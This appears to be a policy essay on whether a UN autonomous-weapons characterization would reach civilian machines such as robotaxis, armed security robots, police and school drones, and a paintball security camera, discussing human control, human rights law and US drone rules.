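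The fourth step of the equivalence argument is more dangerous than it first appears. If choosing a collision counted as selecting a target, and a car counted as a weapon, the robotaxi would be a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and paragraph 35 bis would prohibit it outright because its swerves respond to the presence of people. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by removing the software that compares harms and letting the car hit whoever was in front of it, which would protect nobody.

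A drafter who borrowed the phrase for a broader law, such as one on "autonomous systems", would lose the protection of the word "LAWS". It would be safer to ban systems in which a person's presence triggers the use of force against that person. That ban would cover a mine and a sentry gun, but not brakes or bonnets. It would not cover a swerve either, because the pedestrians whose presence triggers it are the ones the car is steering away from. It would probably cover the car that used a body as a brake, which seems the right result.

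### Machines that do not act for reasons

A pedestrian may object to how a program came to endanger her even if she isn't a target, and some well-known objections to autonomous weapons are also about how the decision is made. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that anyone who decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't because it doesn't act for reasons at all. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who keeps every rule of war and kills only enemy combatants, but is indifferent to their suffering. If it would be troubling to send him to fight, they argue, it should be troubling to send a machine. They consider this a strong reason against such weapons, though one that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

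They saw that the same reasoning might condemn driverless cars. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that they gave two answers. The first is that cars exist to make travel safer, so lethal decisions are not part of their normal function. The second is that cars will rarely make such decisions, whereas a weapon would make them all the time. The three also admitted that these answers might not hold, and that perhaps no autonomous system is fit to make such choices.

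Dombrovszki thinks the answers fail and that philosophers hold weapons to a double standard. He argues that combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of non-combatants, where weapons and cars differ only slightly. Their purposes don't distinguish them either, because an army may deploy autonomous weapons to protect civilians and reach peace sooner.

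Neither reply works very well. The sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets, and Purves and his colleagues object to him anyway, so leaving those killings out of the count assumes that their objection is wrong. Dombrovszki's second point confuses a distant goal with the means to it. An autonomous weapon saves a village by killing the people attacking it, but hitting a cyclist does not help a taxi reach the station. Anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect can therefore draw the moral line that Dombrovszki says is missing.

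But that line doesn't fully answer the worry about reasons, which could apply to side effects too. If someone endangers one person to save another, we might want them to understand what is at stake for both. Human drivers, though, rarely manage this. Someone who swerves in panic has weighed nothing, so replacing them with software loses little. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) makes a related reply about war, arguing that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal and that a machine unable to act for bad reasons may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and calls the original argument unsound.

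Two other objections are harder to extend to cars. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, trace much of the unease to a kind of contract between soldiers. People who join an army give up their right not to be targeted by other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. They don't give it up to machines, so an army that hands the killing to one breaks the contract. Pedestrians have no such contract, so any wrong a robotaxi does them must be of a different kind. Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but grants that the strongest version of the argument requires seeing the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the disrespect must be in what its users did.

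### Trolleys, risk and sorting by sensor

Much of the writing on driverless cars starts from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that this is a poor model for crash planning. The bystander is alone and must decide at once, while many people decide how a car will crash, long beforehand, with time to consider whatever seems relevant. The puzzle also leaves out moral and legal responsibility, which people planning for real crashes cannot ignore. And the bystander knows who will die, while engineers have only uncertain estimates of risk.

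Not all of these differences separate cars from weapons. Planning in advance makes them more alike, since an army writing a target profile also sets a policy for cases it has not yet met. Whether choosing early changes who is responsible, or counts as human control, is a separate question. Uncertainty separates them a little. A car that moves half a metre away from a lorry and towards a cyclist has shifted a small risk, and it is a stretch to call that "choosing whom to hurt". But uncertainty can't fully account for the difference, as the example of the sniper's long shot showed.

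Double effect doesn't answer every moral objection either. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The deaths of the innocent passengers would have been a side effect, since the plan would work just as well with an empty plane. The court nevertheless held that the state would be treating them as mere objects. A robotaxi that shifts a few percentage points of risk is very different from a missile fired at an airliner, but the judgment shows that people can have a claim against a plan even when it would work without them.

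Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar claim about data. They argue that a machine that attacks whatever matches a profile reduces a person to a pattern of sensor readings, which Stop Killer Robots calls digital dehumanisation. If this were an objection to any classification of people by sensor, it would be perverse to apply it to cars, because a car has to recognise a child in order to avoid her, and the people its sensors recognise badly are in the most danger.

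The objection is much stronger against using the classification to decide who deserves protection. A car that spared the young before the old would be using a camera reading to judge whose life matters more. The helmet is a borderline case. German law forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, and a helmet is equipment rather than a trait like age or sex, so a manufacturer could argue that it affects only the estimate of injury. The cyclist could reply that the car detected something on her body and shifted the danger to her because of it. An engineer can avoid the dispute by giving all cyclists the same severity score, as Geisslinger's team in effect did by using cruder categories. The car in the example would then have no reason to prefer either lane, so it would sometimes hit the cyclist who was more likely to die.

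## Human control when the choice is programmed in advance

Programming a choice in advance does not count as human intervention, whether the system is a car or a weapon. An engineer who gives every cyclist the same severity score, for example, does so months before the car meets any of them. Paragraph 25's characterization covers systems that work "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A manufacturer would be wrong to argue that its car falls outside this characterization because people chose its priorities and the car only carries them out.

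The person who writes a target profile decides what kind of thing the weapon will attack, but doesn't know which object will match or who will be near it. Suppose an engineer programs a munition in January to attack lorries of a certain shape. If in June it detects one that villagers have borrowed to flee the fighting, it will attack even though nobody decided to attack that particular lorry.

A programmer who sets the risk weights in a car is in the same position. They know roughly how much danger the passenger will bear to protect a cyclist, but they do not know which cyclist, and they are not operating the car when the software applies those weights. The programmer may still be responsible for the result, because paragraph 25 covers only whether an operator intervenes.

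The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted sentence, as EJIL: Talk! reproduces it, omits those words, but it covers whatever a system is capable of doing without intervention. A weapon that could have performed these tasks without an operator adjusting its flight path therefore still qualifies. Because of the omission, a government might argue otherwise, on the grounds that the operator's adjustment is an intervention even if the weapon then finds its own target.

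In practice, whether a weapon can attack without human intervention depends on what it does if its operator does nothing. It can if it fires unless the operator cancels the strike within ten seconds, but not if somebody must approve the strike first.

### Remote assistants

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A level 4 system does all the driving and can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone taking over, but only on the roads and in the areas, weather and other conditions it is built for, which are called its operational design domain. Robotaxis are level 4 vehicles. A level 5 system could drive wherever a competent person could.

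Companies still employ people to help the cars from a distance. SAE's standard distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives a stuck car information or advice. The German company Vay uses remote drivers to bring hire cars to customers in Las Vegas, so those cars do have a human operator. Waymo uses remote assistants, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that they provide guidance and do not drive the vehicles. For instance, an assistant can tell a car which lane is open around a fire engine, and the car's software decides how to use the answer.

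No remote assistant could respond fast enough to choose between two crashes. If the signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the assistant needs two seconds to understand the picture, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres before the answer arrives.

Even when a decision is not urgent, waiting for human approval can create a hazard if the assistants receive too many requests. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars became a hazard by stopping in the streets and holding up traffic. The company explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed.

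Germany's 2021 act requires that a named natural person, the technical supervisor, be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, and the accident-avoidance system still has to act alone in an emergency. The act therefore also regulates how the system may weigh human lives.

### What the experts' report asks of commanders

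Separate paragraphs of the experts' report deal with how people should control a weapon that meets the characterization. The GGE on LAWS draft set out the measures in detail. It said that states should:

- keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
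- ensure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The limits on time and place keep a commander's judgement from becoming outdated. A road that carries only army traffic at noon may be full of refugees by evening. The limit on engagements restricts how many errors a weapon can make. If it has a 5% chance of choosing wrongly in each engagement and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in twenty engagements is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the errors all come from the same fault in the target profile, the weapon may repeat one mistake twenty times.

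By July 2026 the list no longer included the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted it back in a narrower form, limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then but no longer one by the time the weapon strikes.

Delegations disputed the word "control" itself. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. Some delegations objected that existing IHL does not contain the concept. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could meet present-day problems, not whether the words were already in the law. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control", and to keep the measures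 on deactivation and changes to a mission.

The adopted report requires control. But in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, In den Bosch describes "control and human judgment", and Turkey's delegate had used the same order on the night of adoption. In that order, "human" no longer modifies "control". The difference may be small in practice, since the report still specifies how people exercise both, but a reluctant government could use the wording to argue that the control need not be human.

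Turkey also said that it reads paragraph 36(d) as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Navigation is unlikely to be controversial, but self-protection could include shooting at whoever approaches, and it is in doubt whether prior authorisation is adequate control for that purpose. Turkey's statement does not bind anyone else, though no delegate answered it before the chair suspended the meeting.

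Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further references that were removed in the final days: design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. On 3 September, In den Bosch was still trying to keep some disputed terms by explaining what they required, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had also weakened the December draft's requirement that commanders and operators understand what a weapon could do. The new version required only that it "can be understood".

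Removing "design and development" from the control measures matters most when the choice is programmed in advance, because the measures now contain less about the stage at which the engineer works. Legal reviews fill part of the gap because they begin while a weapon is still being studied. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the report places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous functions.

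### The same measures on the road

Robotaxis already work under rules that resemble several of the draft measures.

| December 2025 draft, for weapons | Nearest equivalent for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Limits on duration and area | Operational design domain |
| Limits on types of target | None; the software lists things to avoid |
| Limit on number of engagements | None; no number of collisions is permitted |
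| No significant change to the mission without a human | Rules on software updates |
| Timely deactivation | Safe stop, and a remote order to stop |

Two rows are empty because only one of the machines is meant to hit things. The entries in the other rows are more similar, but the operational design domain serves a different purpose from a weapon's perimeter, because it marks where the software is competent. Even if a weapon could reliably recognise tanks across a whole province, its commander would still need a smaller area, since nobody can judge the danger to civilians across a province for a week.

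Stopping a failing car can also cause harm. The car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually stationary and out of traffic. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and, as designed, pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. A weapon that destroys itself when it loses contact with its operator raises a similar problem, because its falling wreckage and explosive can still hurt people.

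Road rules on software updates are stricter in some countries. UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to track every software version and determine whether an update affects a function that authorities approved. If it does, they may need a new approval. The United States has no such approval step and relies on recalls. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some had driven past stopped school buses.

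In den Bosch settled on the word "material" to describe the changes to weapons that matter, because he found terms such as "substantially" ambiguous, but "material" is not obviously clearer. In the worked example, changing only one exponent in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula moved the danger from the pedestrian to the cyclist. A reviewer would do better to compare what the machine does before and after an update than to ask how much of the code is new. Horan and colleagues call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems, which would be worthwhile only if reviewers tested behaviour in this way.

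### Tracking and tracing

None of these rules explains why a choice made months earlier should count as human control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation meant for both weapons and cars. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people control what they do when their action comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to machines with two conditions.

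The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a soldier surrenders, the people who sent the weapon have a reason not to kill him, so a weapon that tracks their reasons must not fire at him. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and effects and recognises their own moral responsibility for them.

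Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment, so control can exist when nobody is operating the machine. It can also be missing when somebody is sitting in it, as when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 while she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Everyone who worked on the car presumably had a reason not to hit her, but the software could not track that reason. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They traced the death to the driver, who had not designed the software and could not have known all its gaps.

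A robotaxi can satisfy tracking if its cost function gives weight to everyone's safety and its sensors detect everyone reasonably well. The exponent is a concern, though, because if nobody chose it to move risk from one person to another, the car's behaviour changes with a number that doesn't reflect anyone's reasons. Tracing would most plausibly lead to whoever approved the safety case, provided that person knew how the car trades one road user's danger against another's. When a neural network has learned the trade-off, nobody knows it until the company measures it. The remote assistant is a poor candidate because they didn't choose the weights and had no time to intervene.

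The patrol robot with an electroshock weapon is harder to bring under human control in this sense. A robot that shocks anyone who crosses a line responds to the property owner's wish to keep people out, but it may not respond to more important reasons, such as that the intruder is a lost child or is already leaving. Requiring a guard to approve each shock takes the robot outside paragraph 25 but does not necessarily provide this kind of control. A guard who supervises a dozen robots and has five seconds to look at a blurred image will probably approve whatever the software recommends. Tracing also requires someone who understands enough about both the robot and the site, and this knowledge is divided. The manufacturer knows how often the robot mistakes a phone for a knife, and the guard knows who uses the car park at night.

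### Whether anyone could enforce it

Critics find this account too vague for law. It doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant or how reliably a machine must respond to them, so an inspector would have nothing to measure when deciding whether a robotaxi responds to "relevant moral reasons". A company could also always name some reason that its product tracks.

In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Santoni de Sio and colleagues tried to make the account more usable by proposing four properties that designers could work towards. The system should have an explicit domain of morally acceptable situations, in addition to its technical one. People and machine should have compatible pictures of the task. Anyone held responsible should have the ability and authority to match that responsibility. The machine's actions should be clearly linked to people who know they are responsible for them. Defenders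 of the account can add that law already works with broad standards, such as "reasonable care" and IHL's duty to take "feasible" precautions, neither of which is exact by itself.

The reply works better for tracing than for tracking. A regulator can require a named person to sign off the risk weights, test whether that person has seen the crash simulations, and keep the record for a court. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate at the talks similarly wanted to keep human control in the text because, without it, nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a violation. A regulator can also test tracking by changing one fact in a simulation and seeing whether the machine acts differently, but someone must first decide which facts should matter. German legislators have decided part of this for cars by putting human life first and excluding personal characteristics.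 The inspector of an electroshock robot would need an equally definite list of the facts that should stop it from firing.

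## Security robots and drones that use force on people

Unlike a robotaxi, which hurts people when a journey goes wrong, a security machine with a stun gun hurts people when it works as intended. Its makers can't use the arguments that keep cars and delivery drones outside paragraph 25, because it plainly has a weapon and a target. Security machines differ mainly in whether a person decides to use force. Many only patrol and report what they detect. Some pursue people or block their way. A smaller number carry a weapon that a person fires by remote control, and a few can fire without human approval.

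### Patrol and pursuit

Knightscope's K5, a wheeled robot that weighs well over 100 kg, patrols American car parks and shopping centres, records video and alerts guards. In July 2016, a K5 knocked down a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His parents said it kept going and ran over his foot, while the company said it had swerved to avoid him. On either account, the collision was an accident, similar to one involving a delivery cart.

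Police drones mostly watch and follow. The police in St. Petersburg, Florida, fly 14 of them as "eyes in the sky" for their intelligence centre, according to Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026). The drone keeps the suspect in view, and officers make the arrest. The drone itself uses no force, but if it follows the wrong person, an armed officer may confront someone innocent.

Sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County went slightly further in 2026, when they used a magnet on a drone to disarm a suspect during a standoff (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026). This was physical interference with a person, though hardly an attack.

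### Force by remote control

In July 2016 a gunman shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. After a standoff lasting hours, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. The police chief approved the plan and officers carried it out, so people made every decision.

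San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let the city's police use robots in the same way when lives were in imminent danger. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says San Francisco was the first city to ban deadly police force by robot, but thinks the ban is too narrow because it does not cover Tasers, pepper spray or ramming.

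Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-carrying drone for schools in June 2022, days after the massacre in Uvalde, Texas. According to Government Fleet, an authorised operator would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Axon's own ethics board had considered police use of such a drone for more than a year. The Markup (2023) reported that a majority of the board had advised against even a pilot study weeks before the announcement, and that the board had never discussed mass shootings. Nine of the board's 13 members resigned, according to Police Magazine, and Axon paused the project within days.

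Axon returned to the idea the following year, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. In November 2026 it became the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) puts the deal at $1.2 billion. A few months earlier, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had said the company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF concluded that Skydio will not restrict what any customer does. That goes beyond Bry's statement, which was about the military, but EFF is right that a company's policy is a weak safeguard if the company can drop it.

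Another firm, Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, has put armed drones into schools. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes drones about the size of a pizza, kept in boxes in the corridors. When a teacher presses an alarm button, pilots in Austin take control and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The drones can chirp loudly, fire pepper balls and ram people at speed. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the pilots first sound a siren and order the person to surrender, then use pepper spray if the person refuses. The teacher therefore decides to launch the drones, and a pilot who may be a thousand miles away decides to use force.

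The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which calls the maker Mithril Defense, reported that at least nine schools were due to have the drones by July 2026: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida planned to install 39.

When Blad wrote in May, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting. They can't get through a closed door unless somebody opens it. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach relies on unrealistic assumptions about attacks, partly because attackers move quickly and several teachers may raise the alarm at once. EFF adds that an attacker might shoot at the drone and hit children running away behind it. The public demonstrations EFF had seen used mannequins, which don't move or shoot.

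In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, which make walking robots, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They said they did not object to technology that governments already used for defence and policing. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had shown a four-legged robot with another company's rifle on its back at an army trade fair in 2021. Chinese soldiers displayed a similar machine in Cambodia in 2024, and an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower to the public the same year. According to public accounts, people fire these weapons by remote control. The pledge does not bind companies that did not sign it, and customers can still attach weapons to the signatories' robots themselves.

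### A turret that fires by itself

The clearest civilian case of a machine using force on its own is PaintCam Eve, a home security camera. It combines face recognition with a paintball gun, and a Slovenian start-up showed it at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2025, according to *Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders* (Shandil, 2025). *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*, in Popular Science, describes a promotional video in which the device warns a stranger, counts down for five seconds and then shoots him in the chest. According to Core77, the owner can load tear gas instead, or set the device to require approval by phone before it fires.

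In automatic mode, the owner chooses in advance who may pass, and the software selects who gets hit. Unlike a military target profile, which describes what to attack, the camera's list of known faces identifies whom to spare. This is worse for strangers because anyone not on the list, such as a courier or a lost child, is a possible target by default. This description relies on the maker's claims, and a promotional video is poor evidence of how well the recognition works.

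Courts ruled on simpler devices of this kind long ago. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages of $30,000 against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone opening a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. Under the court's rule, owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. A paintball is much milder than a shotgun, but by the same rule, an owner who could not lawfully shoot a trespasser for ignoring a five-second warning may not set up a camera-controlled paintball gun to do it.

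### The convention's limit to armed conflict

The CCW would not cover the camera even if it fired bullets. The original 1980 convention covers wars between states, and a 2001 amendment extends it to conflicts inside a state for parties that accept the amendment. The amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 began its characterization with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in the square brackets that mark disputed text. A police robot that chose and shot suspects by itself could therefore match paragraph 25 in every detail without breaking any rule in a protocol based on it.

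The limit depends on the situation, not on whether soldiers or police use the weapon, so some cases are hard to classify. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns in Hebron and above a refugee camp in the occupied West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, and a soldier decides whether to shoot. Crowd control resembles police work, but the law of armed conflict also covers occupation. If the army let the software decide when to fire, governments would have to argue about which body of law governed each shot.

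Privacy International (2026) complains that governments discuss only armed conflict and leave out border control, policing and surveillance, although military technology tends to move quickly into civilian use. The school drones are a loose example, since Marston told Blad that he got the idea from Ukraine's use of drones against Russian forces.

Other treaties handle the boundary in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. The 1997 mine treaty applies in all circumstances. The CCW could also cover more than it usually does, because its 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope. Its protocol on blinding lasers already forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone, including foreign police. Governments could therefore choose to close the gap in the new instrument, provided that none of them objected.

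### What human rights law requires

Outside war, the main limit on police force is the right to life. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived" of life. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which are not a treaty, explain what this means for police. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, summarizes the standard as requiring that force be necessary and proportionate, and that lethal force be a last resort to protect life or prevent serious injury.

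The rules on police use of force are much stricter than the law of war. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier for belonging to the other army, but a police officer needs a reason based on what the person is doing at that moment. The target profile "person holding a gun" might be defensible for a short time on a battlefield that civilians have left, but in a shopping centre it also matches an off-duty officer and a shopkeeper defending the till.

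Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. In later work he argued that police should not use weapons that lack meaningful human control. Police officers are legally required to judge the particular person and circumstances in front of them, and a programmer can't do this because they have to decide in advance, about kinds of people. Heyns also thought that someone facing death should have the chance to appeal to another human being.

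Human Rights Watch's 2025 report adds more practical objections. A machine might miss cues in a voice or a face, could not weigh proportionality, and could not talk a suspect down. The report considers it unlikely that any system will ever read people as well as a person does, although forecasts about what AI will never do have a bad record. Machines can already give warnings, and one that could negotiate is easy to imagine. But the report also points out that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who would raise their hands for an officer may panic and run from a robot, which the robot may treat as a threat. Better sensors would not prevent the panic, because the robot's presence causes it.

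The Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in its 2019 comment on the right to life that states should not develop or deploy autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless their use conforms with that right. The ICRC proposed its ban on targeting persons partly because autonomous weapons might spread to police forces, whose use of them would probably be incompatible with human rights law. A ban on development would help keep these weapons from police even if the CCW never mentioned police, because police forces mostly buy what manufacturers have already developed.

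Human rights treaties bind governments directly, and bind companies only through governments. A government must regulate private guards and punish unlawful killings, but a guard who switches on an armed robot is subject to the ordinary law of assault and self-defence. The farmhouse owners in Iowa were held liable under that law, but it applies only after somebody is hurt.

### The case for armed police machines

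Police forces and manufacturers argue that remote-controlled machines save lives by keeping officers at a distance. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that flying in a non-lethal drone is much less dangerous than sending an armed officer, according to Police Magazine. Police officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives, whereas a remote operator can wait. Senator Jim Justice's office (2026) says such drones would protect people including captives, bystanders and even the suspect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed a bill against armed robots because it made no exception for police. He cited robots that use less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of barricaded buildings, Police Magazine reports.

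This is a serious argument, but it can also count against using force. If the suspect threatens only a robot, nobody needs defending, and an officer who would have been justified in firing in person may not be justified in firing from the control room. Whether the Dallas bomb was lawful therefore depends on whether the gunman still threatened someone the police could not otherwise protect.

The other doubt is whether less-lethal weapons replace guns or add to them. EFF predicted in 2022 that armed drones would spread from emergencies to everyday policing. Evidence on hand-held Tasers gives this some support. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found in 2018 that after Chicago issued Tasers to many more officers, Taser use rose sharply and injuries to officers fell, but there was no sign that police fired their guns less. One city's experience with a hand-held device doesn't show what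 would happen with drones. Still, a drone is meant to make force easier to use, so those selling it should have to show that it won't lead to more force.

Smith, Newsom and Justice all defend force directed by a human. Their arguments don't support letting a machine decide for itself, because an operator at a safe distance already has the extra time they praise.

### The American ban on armed drones

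Since October 2018, section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act has forbidden anyone to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) lists a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. That definition is broad enough that drones that light controlled fires or set off avalanches also need permission, according to Rupprecht Law, an aviation lawyer's site.

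The ban was still in force in April 2026, when Senator Justice introduced the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would reaffirm it. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) writes for EFF that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots. At the federal level, this is right about ground robots but overstates the case for drones, because Section 363 contains no exception for police. Justice wants a streamlined procedure for SWAT teams because they need the FAA's approval. The ban may not apply indoors, including in school corridors, because the FAA does not generally regulate flights inside buildings.

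The Senate bill and its House counterpart, U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a trial of police drones with "nonlethal" weapons against active shooters. They define a weapon as nonlethal if its makers designed it, and police mainly use it, to incapacitate people while minimising deaths, and if its effects are intended to be reversible. Yet both bills would allow weapons that also meet the statutory definition of a dangerous weapon. A Taser could thus count as both nonlethal and readily capable of killing without contradiction, because the bills define nonlethal weapons by their purpose, while the dangerous-weapon definition covers what a weapon can do.

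Both bills refer to operators and their training. Neither requires a person to approve each shot, and both allow the drone to carry "targeting sensors".

### Whether a less-lethal weapon is capable of killing

If a soldier used one of these machines in a war, the convention's limit to armed conflict would no longer exclude it. If the machine fires by itself, it would then be unclear only whether it is capable of acting "in a way that results in loss of life".

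Less-lethal weapons can kill people, but rarely do. A 2009 medical study of 1,201 people shocked by American police found that 99.75% had only mild injuries or none. Reuters counted 1,005 deaths in the United States by 2017 after encounters in which police used Tasers. Of the 712 autopsy findings it obtained, 153 listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. These figures are compatible because police have used Tasers so many times. A pepper ball also killed Victoria Snelgrove, a student in a Boston crowd, when it struck her in the eye in 2004.

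Drafters could set the threshold for the likelihood of death in at least three places. If any physical possibility of death is enough, paragraph 25 covers the paintball camera, and the reference to loss of life excludes almost no weapons. If death must be more likely than not, the text excludes too much. An autonomous machine gun might not count as lethal, because only about 30% of American soldiers hit in the Second World War died, and about 10% in the early years of the Iraq war.

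The sensible threshold lies between them and treats a weapon as lethal if its manufacturer should expect deaths from normal use over time. Suppose a stun weapon kills one person in every 5,000 it is fired at. An army that expects to fire it 20,000 times should expect four deaths, even though no individual shot is likely to kill. Under this threshold, an electroshock robot that fires by itself is a lethal autonomous weapon system. It is unclear whether the paintball camera qualifies, because a shot to the chest is very unlikely to kill and the chance of hitting the face depends on how well the camera aims.

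| Machine | Who decides to use force | Would paragraph 25 cover it in a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot or pursuit drone | nobody; guards or officers respond | no |
| Dallas robot with explosive | police commanders | no, because people operated it |
| School drone | a remote pilot | no, for as long as it needs a pilot to attack |
| Electroshock robot that fires by itself | the software | yes, if deaths are expected in normal use |
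| Paintball camera | the software, or the owner by phone | doubtful |

Paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, so a machine that can fire by itself, like the camera, is still covered when it is set to ask a person first. An army that bought electroshock robots with the same two modes would own autonomous weapons from the day of delivery, even if its standing orders kept every robot in manual mode.

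## What civilian and military targeting software share

An electroshock robot that fires by itself and a robotaxi that brakes for a child both start by finding a person in a camera image. Companies sell the software and sensors for this to almost anyone, and hobbyists give some of the software away. An army or armed group that has these parts still needs others to build a weapon, and how many it needs affects what governments can usefully control.

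### The stages side by side

Engineers usually divide driving and drone software into five stages. The machine detects the objects around it, tracks each one from moment to moment, predicts where each will go, plans a path, and controls the steering or motors to follow that path. It repeats the cycle many times a second.

Armed forces have their own sequence for targets that turn up unexpectedly, which the Lieber Institute lists as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. "Fix" means establishing an object's exact position, "target" covers the decision to attack and the choice of weapon, and "exploit" means collecting any intelligence the strike yields.

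| Driving or drone software | Military step | Common to both | Mainly military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find, fix | sensors, recognising and locating objects | finding things that someone has hidden |
| Track | Track | following one object through successive images | keeping hold of an object that tries to escape |
| Predict | part of several steps | estimating where an object will be | allowing for deliberate evasion |
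| Plan | Target | comparing options and choosing one | checking legal status, approving an attack |
| Control | Engage | steering, stable flight | releasing or detonating a weapon |
| Logs and crash reports | Exploit, assess | recording what happened | deciding whether to attack again |

The two sequences are most similar at the beginning. A program that finds lorries in a video, for example, works the same way for civilian and military users. The biggest difference is in the middle, because the military "target" step is largely a matter of legal and tactical judgement.

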